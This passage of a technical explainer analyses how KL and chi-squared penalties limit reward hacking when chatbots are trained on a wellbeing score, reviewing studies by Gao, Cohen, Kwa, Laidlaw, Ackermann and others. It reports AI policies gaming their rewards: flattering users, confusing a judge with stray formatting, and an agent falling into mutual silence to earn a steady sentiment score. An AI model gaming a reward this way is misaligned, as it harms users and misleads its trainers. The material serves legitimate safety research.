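$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerators over all replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this formula into the objective gives $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the KL divergence depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

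So each reply keeps its reference probability, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. In the example of the silent sister, the flattering reply A scores 2 points more than the questioning reply B and the two start at even odds, so the penalty has these effects:

| Price per nat, β | Factor by which the odds of A over B rise | Probability of A | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.11 |
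| 0.91 | 9 | 90% | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 98% | 0.60 |

Even a policy that always flatters is only $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, from this reference model, so a ceiling of 0.7 nats would not restrain it.

The formula also implies that two replies with the same score keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this as a baseline for studying how models game a reward. If a wellbeing reward gives helpful and hollow replies the same score, ideal penalized training makes both more common by the same factor, so the ratio of hollow to helpful replies stays what it was in the reference model.

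Real training departs from this baseline because a model uses the same parameters for every conversation. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 64 multiplication problems, rewarding both the right answer and one chosen wrong answer to each. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, the share fell to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, with wide variation between runs, and at a learning rate three times higher it rose by 60 percentage points. Li and colleagues used plain gradient steps to increase the reward, so a KL penalty might have softened the effect. But a reward model that overrates flattery probably does so in nearly every conversation, and shared parameters amplify that kind of error.

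### A fixed penalty or a fixed budget

A team can fix the penalty coefficient $\beta$ and accept whatever KL divergence from the reference model results, or cap the divergence at $K$ nats and let $\beta$ adjust. Within one conversation the two methods are interchangeable, because every cap that restrains the policy corresponds to some $\beta$. When the rewards change, the $\beta$ that matches a given cap can change too, so the two methods can produce different policies.

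Suppose the scores of the reference model's replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The formula then raises the average score by $s^2/\beta$ and moves the model $s^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats from the reference. Doubling the spread of the scores quadruples this distance at the same $\beta$, so a team that rescales its reward or adds a component to it changes its limit even if it leaves $\beta$ alone. With a fixed budget of $K$ nats, the average score rises by $s\sqrt{2K}$ and the distance stays at $K$ however the reward is scaled.

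In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) first trained a language model with a fixed coefficient on the KL penalty. Once the model found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and a coefficient large enough to prevent this kept the model from learning anything. They switched to a policy architecture that cannot exceed a KL budget.

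With a KL budget, a policy will use up the whole budget even for a negligible gain in score. With a penalty, it moves away from the reference model only as long as another nat of KL divergence raises the score by at least $\beta$. A team can use both, relying on the penalty in ordinary conversations and keeping the budget as a hard limit in case the penalty isn't enough.

### When the score's errors are plain noise

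The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the true wellbeing resulting from the reference model's replies follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the score equals true wellbeing plus independent bell-curve noise of the same variance. The score then has variance 2, so $s = \sqrt{2}$.

If the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 2 nats, its average score rises by $\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2 \times 2} = 2.83$. Because noise accounts for half of the variance in the score, true wellbeing rises by half as much, or 1.41. With a perfect score, it would rise by 2.00. In general, a divergence of $K$ nats raises wellbeing by $\sqrt{K}$, which keeps growing with $K$, so in this case a limit only reduces the gain.

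This result assumes the bell curve and errors that are unrelated to wellbeing. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the result can fail. Differentiating the solution shows that as $1/\beta$ grows, the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score among the policy's current replies. Average true wellbeing therefore rises only while better replies tend to score higher.

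Now suppose that the score overrates replies that please the user but are bad for her, and that its errors have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with true wellbeing. The score still has variance 2, but its covariance with wellbeing is $1 - 0.75 \times 2 = -0.5$. Training to a KL divergence of 2 nats from the reference model again raises the score by 2.83, but it now lowers true wellbeing by 0.71. Training does harm from the start here, and the penalty only determines how much. A team can look for the problem before training by collecting follow-up outcomes for the reference model's replies and checking whether they rise with the score, although noise in the outcomes makes this slow.

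### What a budget guarantees

A budget limits the damage even when nobody knows anything about the errors. Let true wellbeing lie on a scale of width $w$, and let $\delta$ be the share of probability that training moves from some replies to others. In the worst case, all of it moves from replies at the top of the scale to replies at the bottom, so average wellbeing changes by at most $w\delta$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that $\delta \le \sqrt{K/2}$ for a policy within $K$ nats of the reference model. Together these give

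$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[W] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[W]\,\big| \le w\sqrt{K/2},$$

where $W$ is true wellbeing. The inequality is fairly tight for the two sisters. Training moved 40 percentage points of probability at a distance of 0.37 nats, where Pinsker's inequality allows 43.

On a scale from 0 to 10, average wellbeing can't move by more than $10\sqrt{0.01}$, or 1 point, at 0.02 nats. At 2 nats the bound is 10 points, the whole scale, so it guarantees nothing. A divergence of 0.02 nats is enough to raise the probability of a reply from 50% to 60%. With 2 nats, a policy can always give one kind of reply if the reference model already gives it at least 13.5% of the time, or about once in seven conversations. Many reference models flatter more often than that, so a 2-nat limit would let a policy flatter every time.

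The bound applies to gains as well as losses, so a chatbot limited to 0.02 nats can't improve its users' wellbeing by more than 1 point either. The bound also depends on $w$, which need not be the full range of the questionnaire. If no reply could change a user's answers by more than 1 point, then $w = 1$ and even a policy with no KL limit could do at most 1 point of damage. A team might reasonably assume this about a chat about a dull day at work, but not about a conversation with someone in crisis.

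### How budgets add up

KL divergence adds up over a conversation. The user's messages contribute nothing, because she responds to a given transcript in the same way whichever policy wrote it, but each chatbot turn adds to the total. In the same example, 20 turns at 0.02 nats come to 0.4 nats, and the guarantee weakens from 1 point to $10\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 4.5. The guarantee disappears after 100 turns. To keep it at 1 point over 20 turns, a team can allow only 0.001 nats per turn.

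Many people return to the same chatbot for months. A guarantee covering their whole history would require a limit on the total KL divergence from the reference model over that history, and a limit on each reply does little to bound that total.

Averaging over users has a similar problem. Suppose a team caps the average at 0.02 nats per conversation, and one conversation in a hundred is emotional. A policy could match the reference model on the other 99 and diverge from it by 2 nats on the emotional one. The average user's wellbeing still couldn't move by more than 1 point, but the bound wouldn't protect people in emotional conversations.

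Ordinary penalized training pushes in this direction, since the KL divergence grows with the square of the spread in scores. If scores vary ten times as much in emotional conversations as in routine ones, each emotional conversation has 100 times the divergence. Under the same average cap, the emotional 1% would account for half of the total, or about 1 nat per conversation, and the bound for them would be 7 points. Training logs usually show only the average KL, so a team should cap the divergence per conversation, or at least track its highest values and report emotional conversations separately.

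### Whether a penalty does better than stopping early

Gao and colleagues tested whether a penalty, besides limiting how far a policy moves, also leads to better replies at the same distance. They trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy of the same size at several penalty strengths. The gold score depended only on the distance from the starting policy, so a stronger penalty acted like stopping training earlier.

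The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given distance, so it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues therefore left it out of their other experiments. They warn that the result could be especially sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a team chooses before training. PPO also keeps each new policy close to a recent one, which indirectly slows movement away from the starting model. The researchers do not know why this led to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

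Lambert takes the opposite view, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance but may require more training steps. He gives no data for it. Later experiments support parts of both positions.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports runs in which 25% of the training labels were wrong. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization took a penalty weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced final quality. When the researchers trained five reward models and used either the lowest score or an average that was lowered when the models disagreed, a weight of 0.01 was enough and did not notably reduce quality. A much smaller penalty can therefore be enough when something else is also correcting the score. However, like Lambert's check with two reward models, combining the scores this way does not catch flattery that the raters themselves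 liked.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, compared several penalty weights and found that the gold score kept rising only while the policy stayed close to its starting point. They attribute this to a mismatch between the policy's distance from its starting point and its distance from the proxy's training data. The proxy agreed with the gold model 75.9% of the time on replies made up of tokens that its training data supported, compared with 58.1% on other replies. Their method penalizes only the unsupported tokens, and it improved the gold score at distances where the KL penalty had failed. It would do less against flattery, which is common in preference data and therefore well supported.

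The clearest disagreement with Gao comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They stopped all their instruction-following runs early, based on win rate during training, and still found that a penalty helped. The table gives the share of replies that GPT-4.1 nano judged better than a reference answer. The same model had also supplied the training preferences.

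| Size of the Qwen 2.5 policy | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

These are finished runs with a penalty weight that the researchers tuned for each size, whereas Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal distances from the reference model, so both results could be right. The comparison of finished runs is more useful to someone who has to ship a model.

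Ackermann and colleagues also show when a penalty helps. They trained models on school math problems with a small language model as judge. Without a penalty, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters learned to confuse the judge with stray brackets and formatting tags, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a penalty, its accuracy rose to 55.5%. When a simple program checked the answers instead, the penalty made no real difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and lowered a smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%.

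This explains why some developers have dropped the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams, which build open models and left the penalty out for tasks with rule-based rewards. A wellbeing reward is more like the language-model judge, because no program can check whether a reply did someone good. The experience of teams training on math is therefore a poor reason to omit the penalty here.

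Ackermann and colleagues also periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy and continued training. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, this raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1% and beat every fixed penalty weight they tried. In theory, resetting the reference $i$ times should lead to the same policy as dividing the penalty weight $\beta$ by $i$. The resets did better, so the result depends on the path training takes as well as how far the policy moves, contrary to what Gao's runs suggested. Ackermann's team attributes the improvement to long training between resets, which settles the policy in regions where the reward changes little and the proxy is more accurate.

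Resetting the reference model has a serious drawback for a wellbeing reward, because the penalty no longer counts the distance covered before each reset. A policy that moves 0.02 nats between resets can end up far from where it started, so the bound on average wellbeing protects users only if the team also measures the distance from the original reference model.

No version of the penalty fixes the flaws in the score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a last-resort hedge, because training still maximizes a flawed proxy, though over a smaller set of policies.

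### Choosing the reference model

The penalty pulls the new policy toward whatever the reference model does, so its usefulness depends on that model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that if the reference policy is poor, a strong penalty keeps the new policy's performance close to the reference's, while a weak one lets the new policy exploit the proxy reward.

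A chatbot that its developers have already tuned to please users is an especially bad reference model, because the penalty meant to prevent gaming would then help preserve flattery. Suppose such a model gives the flattering reply about the sister 90% of the time, and a good wellbeing reward scores the questioning reply 2 points higher. At $\beta = 0.91$ the odds of the questioning reply rise ninefold, as before. That would raise its probability to 90% from even odds, but only to 50% from this model. Reaching 90% would take 1.76 nats from this model, compared with 0.37 from even odds. With a budget of 0.37 nats, the chatbot would still flatter 57% of the time.

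Lambert notes that models that have already had substantial preference training can be much harder to change, and that it is often best to start from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, when steering this sort of behavior. His example is a model that refuses harmless requests, but the advice also applies to flattery.

Even with a sound reference model, there may be no penalty weight that works. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests this in four gridworlds, small simulated environments in which an agent moves around a grid. The researchers looked for a penalty weight that would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe starting policy and a policy that gamed the observed reward. The KL divergence here compares how often each policy ends up in each situation. In two environments, no weight worked in any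 of ten runs. In the other two, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the environment and on how the agents chose their actions.

The penalty weight has to be low enough that the reward gained from real improvement exceeds the penalty, and high enough that the reward gained from gaming does not. No weight can do both when gaming earns a higher score than real improvement and stays closer to the reference model, as flattery often does.

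### Why imitating good counselors may not be enough

Cohen and colleagues argue that a penalty for moving away from a reference model can fail to constrain a chatbot, even if the reference model is trained to predict the writing of people the team trusts, such as experienced counselors. Their paper concerns advanced agents that might cause catastrophes, but the argument applies to any model trained to imitate people.

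The difficulty starts with the direction of the KL divergence. Training an imitator keeps the divergence from the counselors to the imitator small, so the imitator gives reasonable probability to whatever counselors do, but it can still give some probability to things they never do. Suppose counselors never tell a user to stop taking prescribed medication, and the imitator does so once in a thousand replies. This barely increases the divergence from the counselors to the imitator. For a policy identical to the imitator, the divergence from the policy to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the policy to the counselors is infinite, because the policy sometimes does something counselors never do.

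Cohen and colleagues then prove that for an idealized imitator this gap can be large enough to exploit. Their imitator keeps a weighted list of every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave, with more weight on hypotheses that shorter programs can express. Every hypothesis on the list has a twin that makes identical predictions until some event first happens, and from then on predicts whatever maximizes the reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the twin's program is only slightly longer, by $\Delta$ bits, so the twin has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two, because their predictions are the same until then.

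Once the event occurs, a reward-maximizing policy can follow the twins indefinitely with a total KL divergence from the reference model of at most about $\Delta$ bits. More training data barely helps, because although it makes simple unprecedented events rarer, Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

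They looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, an open language model, in an experiment that happens to resemble training on users' moods. An agent built on Mixtral played a teacher, and the unmodified Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. The reference model was also the unmodified Mixtral, and the agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

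The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, so mutual silence brought a steady reward. Starting the silence used up much of the KL budget, but continuing it used almost none, because a model that predicts text gives high probability to a pattern continuing. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the original model's conversations over the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time, and over the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time.

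A distance of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. So although the agent was within 10 nats of the imitator, it was probably further than that from the people the imitator imitated.

The researchers also lengthened the conversations without raising the total KL budget, which lowers the average divergence per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A team tracking KL divergence per token would have thought the longer conversations were safer, so the limit should apply to the total.

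The theorem is about an imitator that no computer can run, and the experiment doesn't test the claim that policies with near-maximal reward are simple. A budget of 10 nats is also far above 2 nats, where the guarantee on a 0–10 scale disappears. But the behavior that wellbeing training has to avoid is often simple and repetitive, such as agreeing with everything or offering the same reassurance every time. Starting such a pattern could increase the KL divergence once, and continuing it would then add almost nothing.

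Limiting the share of probability that moves, instead of the KL divergence, would be worse. Cohen and colleagues show that the only actions that would then become more likely are those that maximize the reward, even when the reference model is a perfect copy of the trusted people. Limiting the KL divergence at least ensures that anything impossible for the reference model stays impossible.

### An imitator that asks for help

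Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Their reference model gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis about the trusted people assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the model asks a human for help.

Suppose three plausible models of a counselor remain. For the message about the sister, the probability of advising the user to cut her off is 30%, 10% and 0% under these models, and the probability of asking about other explanations is 70%, 90% and 100%. The cautious reference model uses the lowest probability for each reply, 0% and 70%, and hands the conversation to a person the other 30% of the time. A policy with any finite KL budget relative to this model will never advise cutting the sister off.

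The guarantee holds because the cautious model uses the minimum probability across the plausible hypotheses. If the true description of the counselors is among them, the model never gives an action more probability than the counselors do, so a policy within $K$ nats of the model is also within $K$ nats of the counselors. The team can make this condition as likely to hold as it wants by keeping more hypotheses, but this leads to more requests for help. These requests become rare over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

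Nobody knows how to build this reference model at a practical cost. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a set of separately trained models might be a start, but hesitate to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic. A chatbot with millions of users would also need people on hand to answer its requests. The method protects users only from what the counselors would never do. If the counselors in the training data sometimes flatter users, the reference model can too, and a budget relative to it will leave room for more flattery.

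## Checking whether rare, very high scores defeat the penalty

A KL penalty depends on an average, and a policy that changes only a few of its replies can keep that average low. Suppose the reference model gives some strange reply once in a trillion times. The trained policy gives it once in a hundred and otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence is

$$0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-12}} + 0.99\,\ln 0.99 = 0.23 - 0.01 = 0.22 \text{ nats}.$$

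The reply has become ten billion times more common, yet this change adds less KL divergence than raising the flattering reply about the sister from 50% to 90%, which added 0.37 nats.

Training makes a rare reply common only if the reply scores high enough to outweigh the penalty. If the other replies all score about the same and this one scores $S$ points more, the best policy under the penalty multiplies its odds by $e^{S/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.91$, a reply that starts with a probability of $10^{-12}$ rises to about one in 70,000 with a lead of 15 points, 1% with 21 points and 99.5% with 30 points. So the penalty works only if scores that far above average are rare enough, which depends on the tail of the score distribution.

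### The theorem about heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every positive $a$, the share of values above $x$ exceeds $e^{-ax}$ once $x$ is large enough. Power laws are heavy-tailed, but normal and exponential distributions are not. The paper proves that if the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any positive KL divergence, some policy reaches that average score while staying within that divergence of the reference model.

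The policy constructed in the proof raises the total probability of replies scoring above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$ and scales down all the others evenly. The promoted replies all score more than $t$, so the average score rises by roughly $c$ or more. If $\bar F(t)$ is the share of the reference model's replies that score above $t$, the KL divergence is at most about $(c/t)\ln(1/\bar F(t))$ for large $t$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises, while the gain in average score stays at roughly $c$ or more.

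The table below shows the penalty for $c = 10$. The policy gives replies above the threshold 1% of the time in the middle column and 0.001% of the time in the last. The average score rises by at least 10 points in every case.

| Share of reference replies scoring above t | Nats at t = 1,000 | Nats at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, $t^{-3}$ | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| Exponential, $e^{-t}$ | 9.9 | 10 |
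| Bell curve with standard deviation 1 | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |

To apply this to a chatbot, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso multiply the probability of each complete reply by a factor that depends only on its score, then work out the resulting next-token probabilities. The argument requires that writing a token simply adds it to the text and that the finished text determines the average score. Both conditions hold in ordinary RLHF. The argument requires no assumption about how the error relates to true wellbeing.

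Kwa and colleagues define the error as the score minus the true value. If the error is heavy-tailed and true wellbeing is light-tailed, a small KL divergence can change average wellbeing only slightly. The score can then rise without limit while users do no better than they did with the reference model, which the researchers call catastrophic Goodhart. Giving the strange reply 1% of the time, for instance, can shift average wellbeing on a 0–10 scale by at most 0.1 points, though the users who receive it could be much worse off than that.

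By contrast, if true wellbeing and the error are light-tailed and independent, and wellbeing has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises true wellbeing without limit. When the score is true wellbeing $V$ plus error $X$, the formula for the best policy contains the factor $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$, which splits into $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$. Because $X$ is independent of $V$, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of $V$. Average wellbeing therefore rises exactly as it would with a perfect score at the same $\beta$, although the error still adds to the KL divergence. This argument requires tails that fall faster than any exponential, like those of a bell curve. The paper's definition of light-tailed also includes exponential tails, for which the penalized objective has no maximum once $\beta$ is small enough.

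The heavy-tail theorem proves that a policy with an enormous score and a tiny divergence exists, but not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues expect that the score and the divergence will more likely grow together under an ordinary penalty, which could still raise true quality. They are more worried about a fixed cap on the divergence. In their toy model, the policy can adjust the quality of its replies, how often it games the reward, and how extreme the gaming is. Once the average score is large, letting quality fall back toward the reference model's level barely lowers the score and leaves more of the allowed divergence for more extreme gaming.

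### Objections to independence

The favorable result requires the error to be independent of true wellbeing. Readers objected to this assumption when Kwa and Thomas presented an earlier version of the work in a forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. One commenter argued that a proxy usually tracks the goal in the ordinary situations that motivated the proxy, but not elsewhere. Such errors don't behave like random noise. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of artificial smiling faces, and an expert may judge honest proposals well and still fall for a very manipulative one.

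Another commenter asked in what realistic situation independence would arise. Without one, the commenter thought, the post's advice amounted to having some story about why the dependence will work in one's favor.

The researchers agreed that independence is a strong assumption. They replied that others had already analyzed goals that conflict with their proxies, and that they wanted to show that optimization can fail even when the error has nothing to do with the goal. They also expected similar results under weaker assumptions. The most natural weaker assumption is that errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true quality, but they found a counterexample showing that the results don't always hold under it.

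In the counterexample, true wellbeing follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The score is exact for replies more than one standard deviation from the average and has bell-curve noise with standard deviation 2 for all the others. Selecting for ever higher scores eventually stops raising average wellbeing, because a very high score comes far more often from a mediocre reply with lucky noise than from an excellent reply. The researchers give the limit of average wellbeing as 0, the reference model's level. The correct limit is 1, because the best of the mediocre replies need the least noise to reach a very high score. If the noise were the same size for every reply, average wellbeing would keep rising without limit, so making the score more accurate for the best replies made the result of heavy optimization worse.

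A third commenter objected to the word "catastrophic", since the outcome is only as bad as not training at all. The researchers replied that they were alluding to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses one skill while learning another, and that the outcome can't be worse when errors are independent of wellbeing. Errors that depend on wellbeing can make training harmful, as in the earlier example of a score that overrates pleasing replies, where wellbeing falls even though every distribution is a bell curve. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence also explains why gold scores fell in Gao's experiments, since the reward models that Kwa's team tested appear to be light-tailed.

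### The tails of two real reward models

They tested two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, then had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens and scored those with Starling.

They judged the tails by plotting the scores against a bell curve and an exponential curve, and by using the Hill estimator, which estimates how slowly a tail falls using only the highest scores. If the tail is heavy, the estimate settles on a steady value as more of those scores are included. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked like a bell curve, and so did Starling's scores on Llama's text, where the Hill estimate never settled. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The result on Llama's text matters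 more, because a real reference model writes sentences, not random tokens.

Sampling can't reach very rare replies, so they also searched for high scores directly. They used accelerated coordinate gradient, a method designed for attacking chatbots, which repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The best sequence it found scored about 2.2, only two or three points above Llama's average, and Llama would produce it with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 points on average. Best-of-n sampling with about 1.7 million replies has the same KL divergence and would raise the score far more.

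The results for both models are therefore consistent with light tails. But the evidence comes from two reward models that were small even in 2024, and from a search of 1,000 steps among more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also infer the tail of the error from the tail of the score. This inference fails if heavy tails in the error and in true quality cancel out, which they consider unlikely.

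### Bounded scales and clipped scores

Whether a wellbeing reward can have this problem depends on its scale. A questionnaire with answers from 0 to 10 has no extreme values. Even if the strange reply earned a perfect 10 and all the others earned 0, giving it 1% of the time would raise the average by 0.1 points and the KL divergence by 0.22 nats, so with any $\beta$ above about 0.45 the change would lower the penalized reward.

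But the reward used in training is rarely the questionnaire itself. A reward model trained to predict the answers usually has no limit on its output, even if every answer in its training data lies between 0 and 10. The sum of bounded scores across turns also has no limit if the policy can prolong the conversation. An AI judge that writes its score as a number could write an extremely large one if nothing checks the format.

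The simplest remedy is to clip the score. If no reply can score more than $H$ points above the reference model's average, the best policy under the penalty can't multiply any reply's probability by more than $e^{H/\beta}$. With $H = 5$ and $\beta = 0.91$, this factor is about 240, so a reply with a one-in-a-trillion chance under the reference model rises to at most about one in four billion. A quantilizer, which samples from the highest-scoring fraction of the reference model's replies, limits this factor directly.

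The limit has to apply to each reply's score. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a bounded function to a policy's average score instead makes the problem worse. A few enormous scores bring the bounded value near its maximum, and the best policies then reduce the KL divergence by leaving all their other replies unchanged.

Clipping scores doesn't remove their bias. A ceiling of 10 would leave the flattering reply about the sister ahead, 8 points to 6. A ceiling of 7 would cut its lead to 1 point, but at $\beta = 0.91$ training would still raise its probability from 50% to 75%. The lower ceiling would also give every reply that scored above 7 the same score.

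Kwa and colleagues warn about this second effect using a stock-trading agent, which would ignore huge gains and losses if its developers clipped its profits. In wellbeing training, a ceiling that is too low would make helping someone through a crisis worth no more than a pleasant chat. A team can leave the bottom of the scale unclipped, because training moves the policy away from very low scores and can't exploit them.

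### How to check the tails

A team that plans to rely on a KL penalty can check its wellbeing reward before training:

1. Score several hundred thousand of the reference model's replies with the reward model's raw output, and keep routine and emotional conversations separate. For each score, plot the logarithm of the share of replies above it. A straight line means an exponential tail, a curve that bends downward means a lighter one, and a curve that flattens out means a heavy one.
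2. Search for high scores deliberately, because even a million samples say little about replies that occur once in a trillion times. The team can swap tokens as Kwa and colleagues did, train a small policy with no penalty at all, and try to talk an AI judge into an extreme mark.
3. For each high-scoring reply, divide its lead $S$ over the average by $\ln(1/q)$, where $q$ is its probability under the reference model. The result is the value of $\beta$ at which the best policy would give that reply half the time. If it is close to the planned $\beta$ or above it, the penalty is too weak. The sequence that Kwa and colleagues found gives less than 0.002, so even a very small penalty would suppress it. A one-in-a-trillion reply with a lead of 100 points gives 3.6, far above 0.91.
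4. Have people read the highest-scoring replies and judge whether they would help anyone. The shape of the tail can't answer this, because a light-tailed score can still be high for the wrong reasons.
5. During training, record the highest scores and the largest log ratios as well as the averages. The policy that gives the strange reply 1% of the time has an average of 0.22 nats, which looks harmless, but the log ratio for that reply alone is 23.

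In the third step, $q$ should be the total probability of all variants of a reply that would earn the same score. For example, if the reward model overrates any reply that ends with a certain phrase, $q$ should be the probability that a reply ends with that phrase, which is much higher than the probability of any one such reply.

### Penalizing the ratio instead of its logarithm

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a penalty that makes extreme changes expensive without any need to find them first. They replace the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which for single replies is

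$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1.$$

The chi-squared divergence is the average ratio of new to old probability, minus one, taken over the trained policy's replies. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. The strange reply has a ratio of $10^{10}$, and the policy gives it 1% of the time, so it adds $0.01 \times 10^{10}$, or 100 million, to the chi-squared divergence. The logarithm of that ratio is only about 23, so the reply adds 0.23 to the KL divergence.

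| Change in the policy | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering reply from 50% to 90% | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Flattering reply from 50% to 100% | 0.69 | 1 |
| Strange reply from one in a trillion to 1% | 0.22 | 100,000,000 |

The χ² penalty stops the runaway because the average of any quantity can shift by at most $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the quantity's standard deviation among the reference model's replies. This holds however heavy the tail is, as long as the standard deviation is finite. Flattery, however, requires only a small divergence from the reference model, whether measured by KL or χ².

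The main theorem in *Correlated Proxies* uses this fact to bound the effect on true quality. Suppose that among the reference model's replies the score has a correlation $r > 0$ with true wellbeing, and measure all gains in the standard deviations of those replies. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{score}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The proof subtracts $r$ times true wellbeing from the score. The remainder has variance $1 - r^2$ among the reference model's replies, so its average can't shift by more than the square-root term. Any further gain in the score must come from true wellbeing.

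The theorem also suggests optimizing the score minus $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the square root of χ², where $\sigma$ is the score's standard deviation. The penalty for the strange reply is then proportional to 10,000 instead of 100 million, which is still far larger than 0.22 nats. If this objective rises above its starting value, true wellbeing has improved as well.

The guarantee is modest for weak proxies. Laidlaw and colleagues show that it can never exceed $\frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where r is the correlation. At χ² = 1, this limit is 0.41 standard deviations for r = 0.7 and 0.15 for r = 0.3. They also construct cases in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero, so the method would leave the reference model unchanged.

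A team would need follow-up outcomes to estimate $r$. Noise in those outcomes lowers the measured correlation, so the team would set a heavier penalty than necessary. If the score is negatively correlated with wellbeing, the theorem doesn't apply.

The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies take in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues also change this, comparing occupancy measures, which record how often each policy ends up in each situation and what it does there. In a simulation of diabetes care, two policies gave similar doses of insulin at every step but led to very different blood sugar levels. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement. The two comparisons are equivalent when training scores one reply at a time, but they can differ over a longer conversation. Slightly more reassurance in each turn could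 leave a user far more dependent on the chatbot after a month, much as small differences in insulin dose add up.

In the experiments, this second change mattered more than the switch to χ². The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each penalty at its best strength. Higher is better, and the diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Training | Diabetes simulation | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
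| Reference policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −48.9 | same as on actions |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −47.6 | same as on actions |

In a pandemic simulation, the best KL penalty on occupancy did slightly better than the best χ² penalty. The chatbot experiment followed Gao's design, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. In that experiment, χ² gave more consistent results without raising quality much. GPT-4o mini preferred the χ² policies' replies to the reference model's in 52.0% to 54.0% of comparisons across the five runs. The KL policies ranged from 11.9% to 53.8%, because the policy in one run learned to exploit the proxy. Five runs with small models are weak evidence, but a team that can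 do only one large run would care about the worst case.

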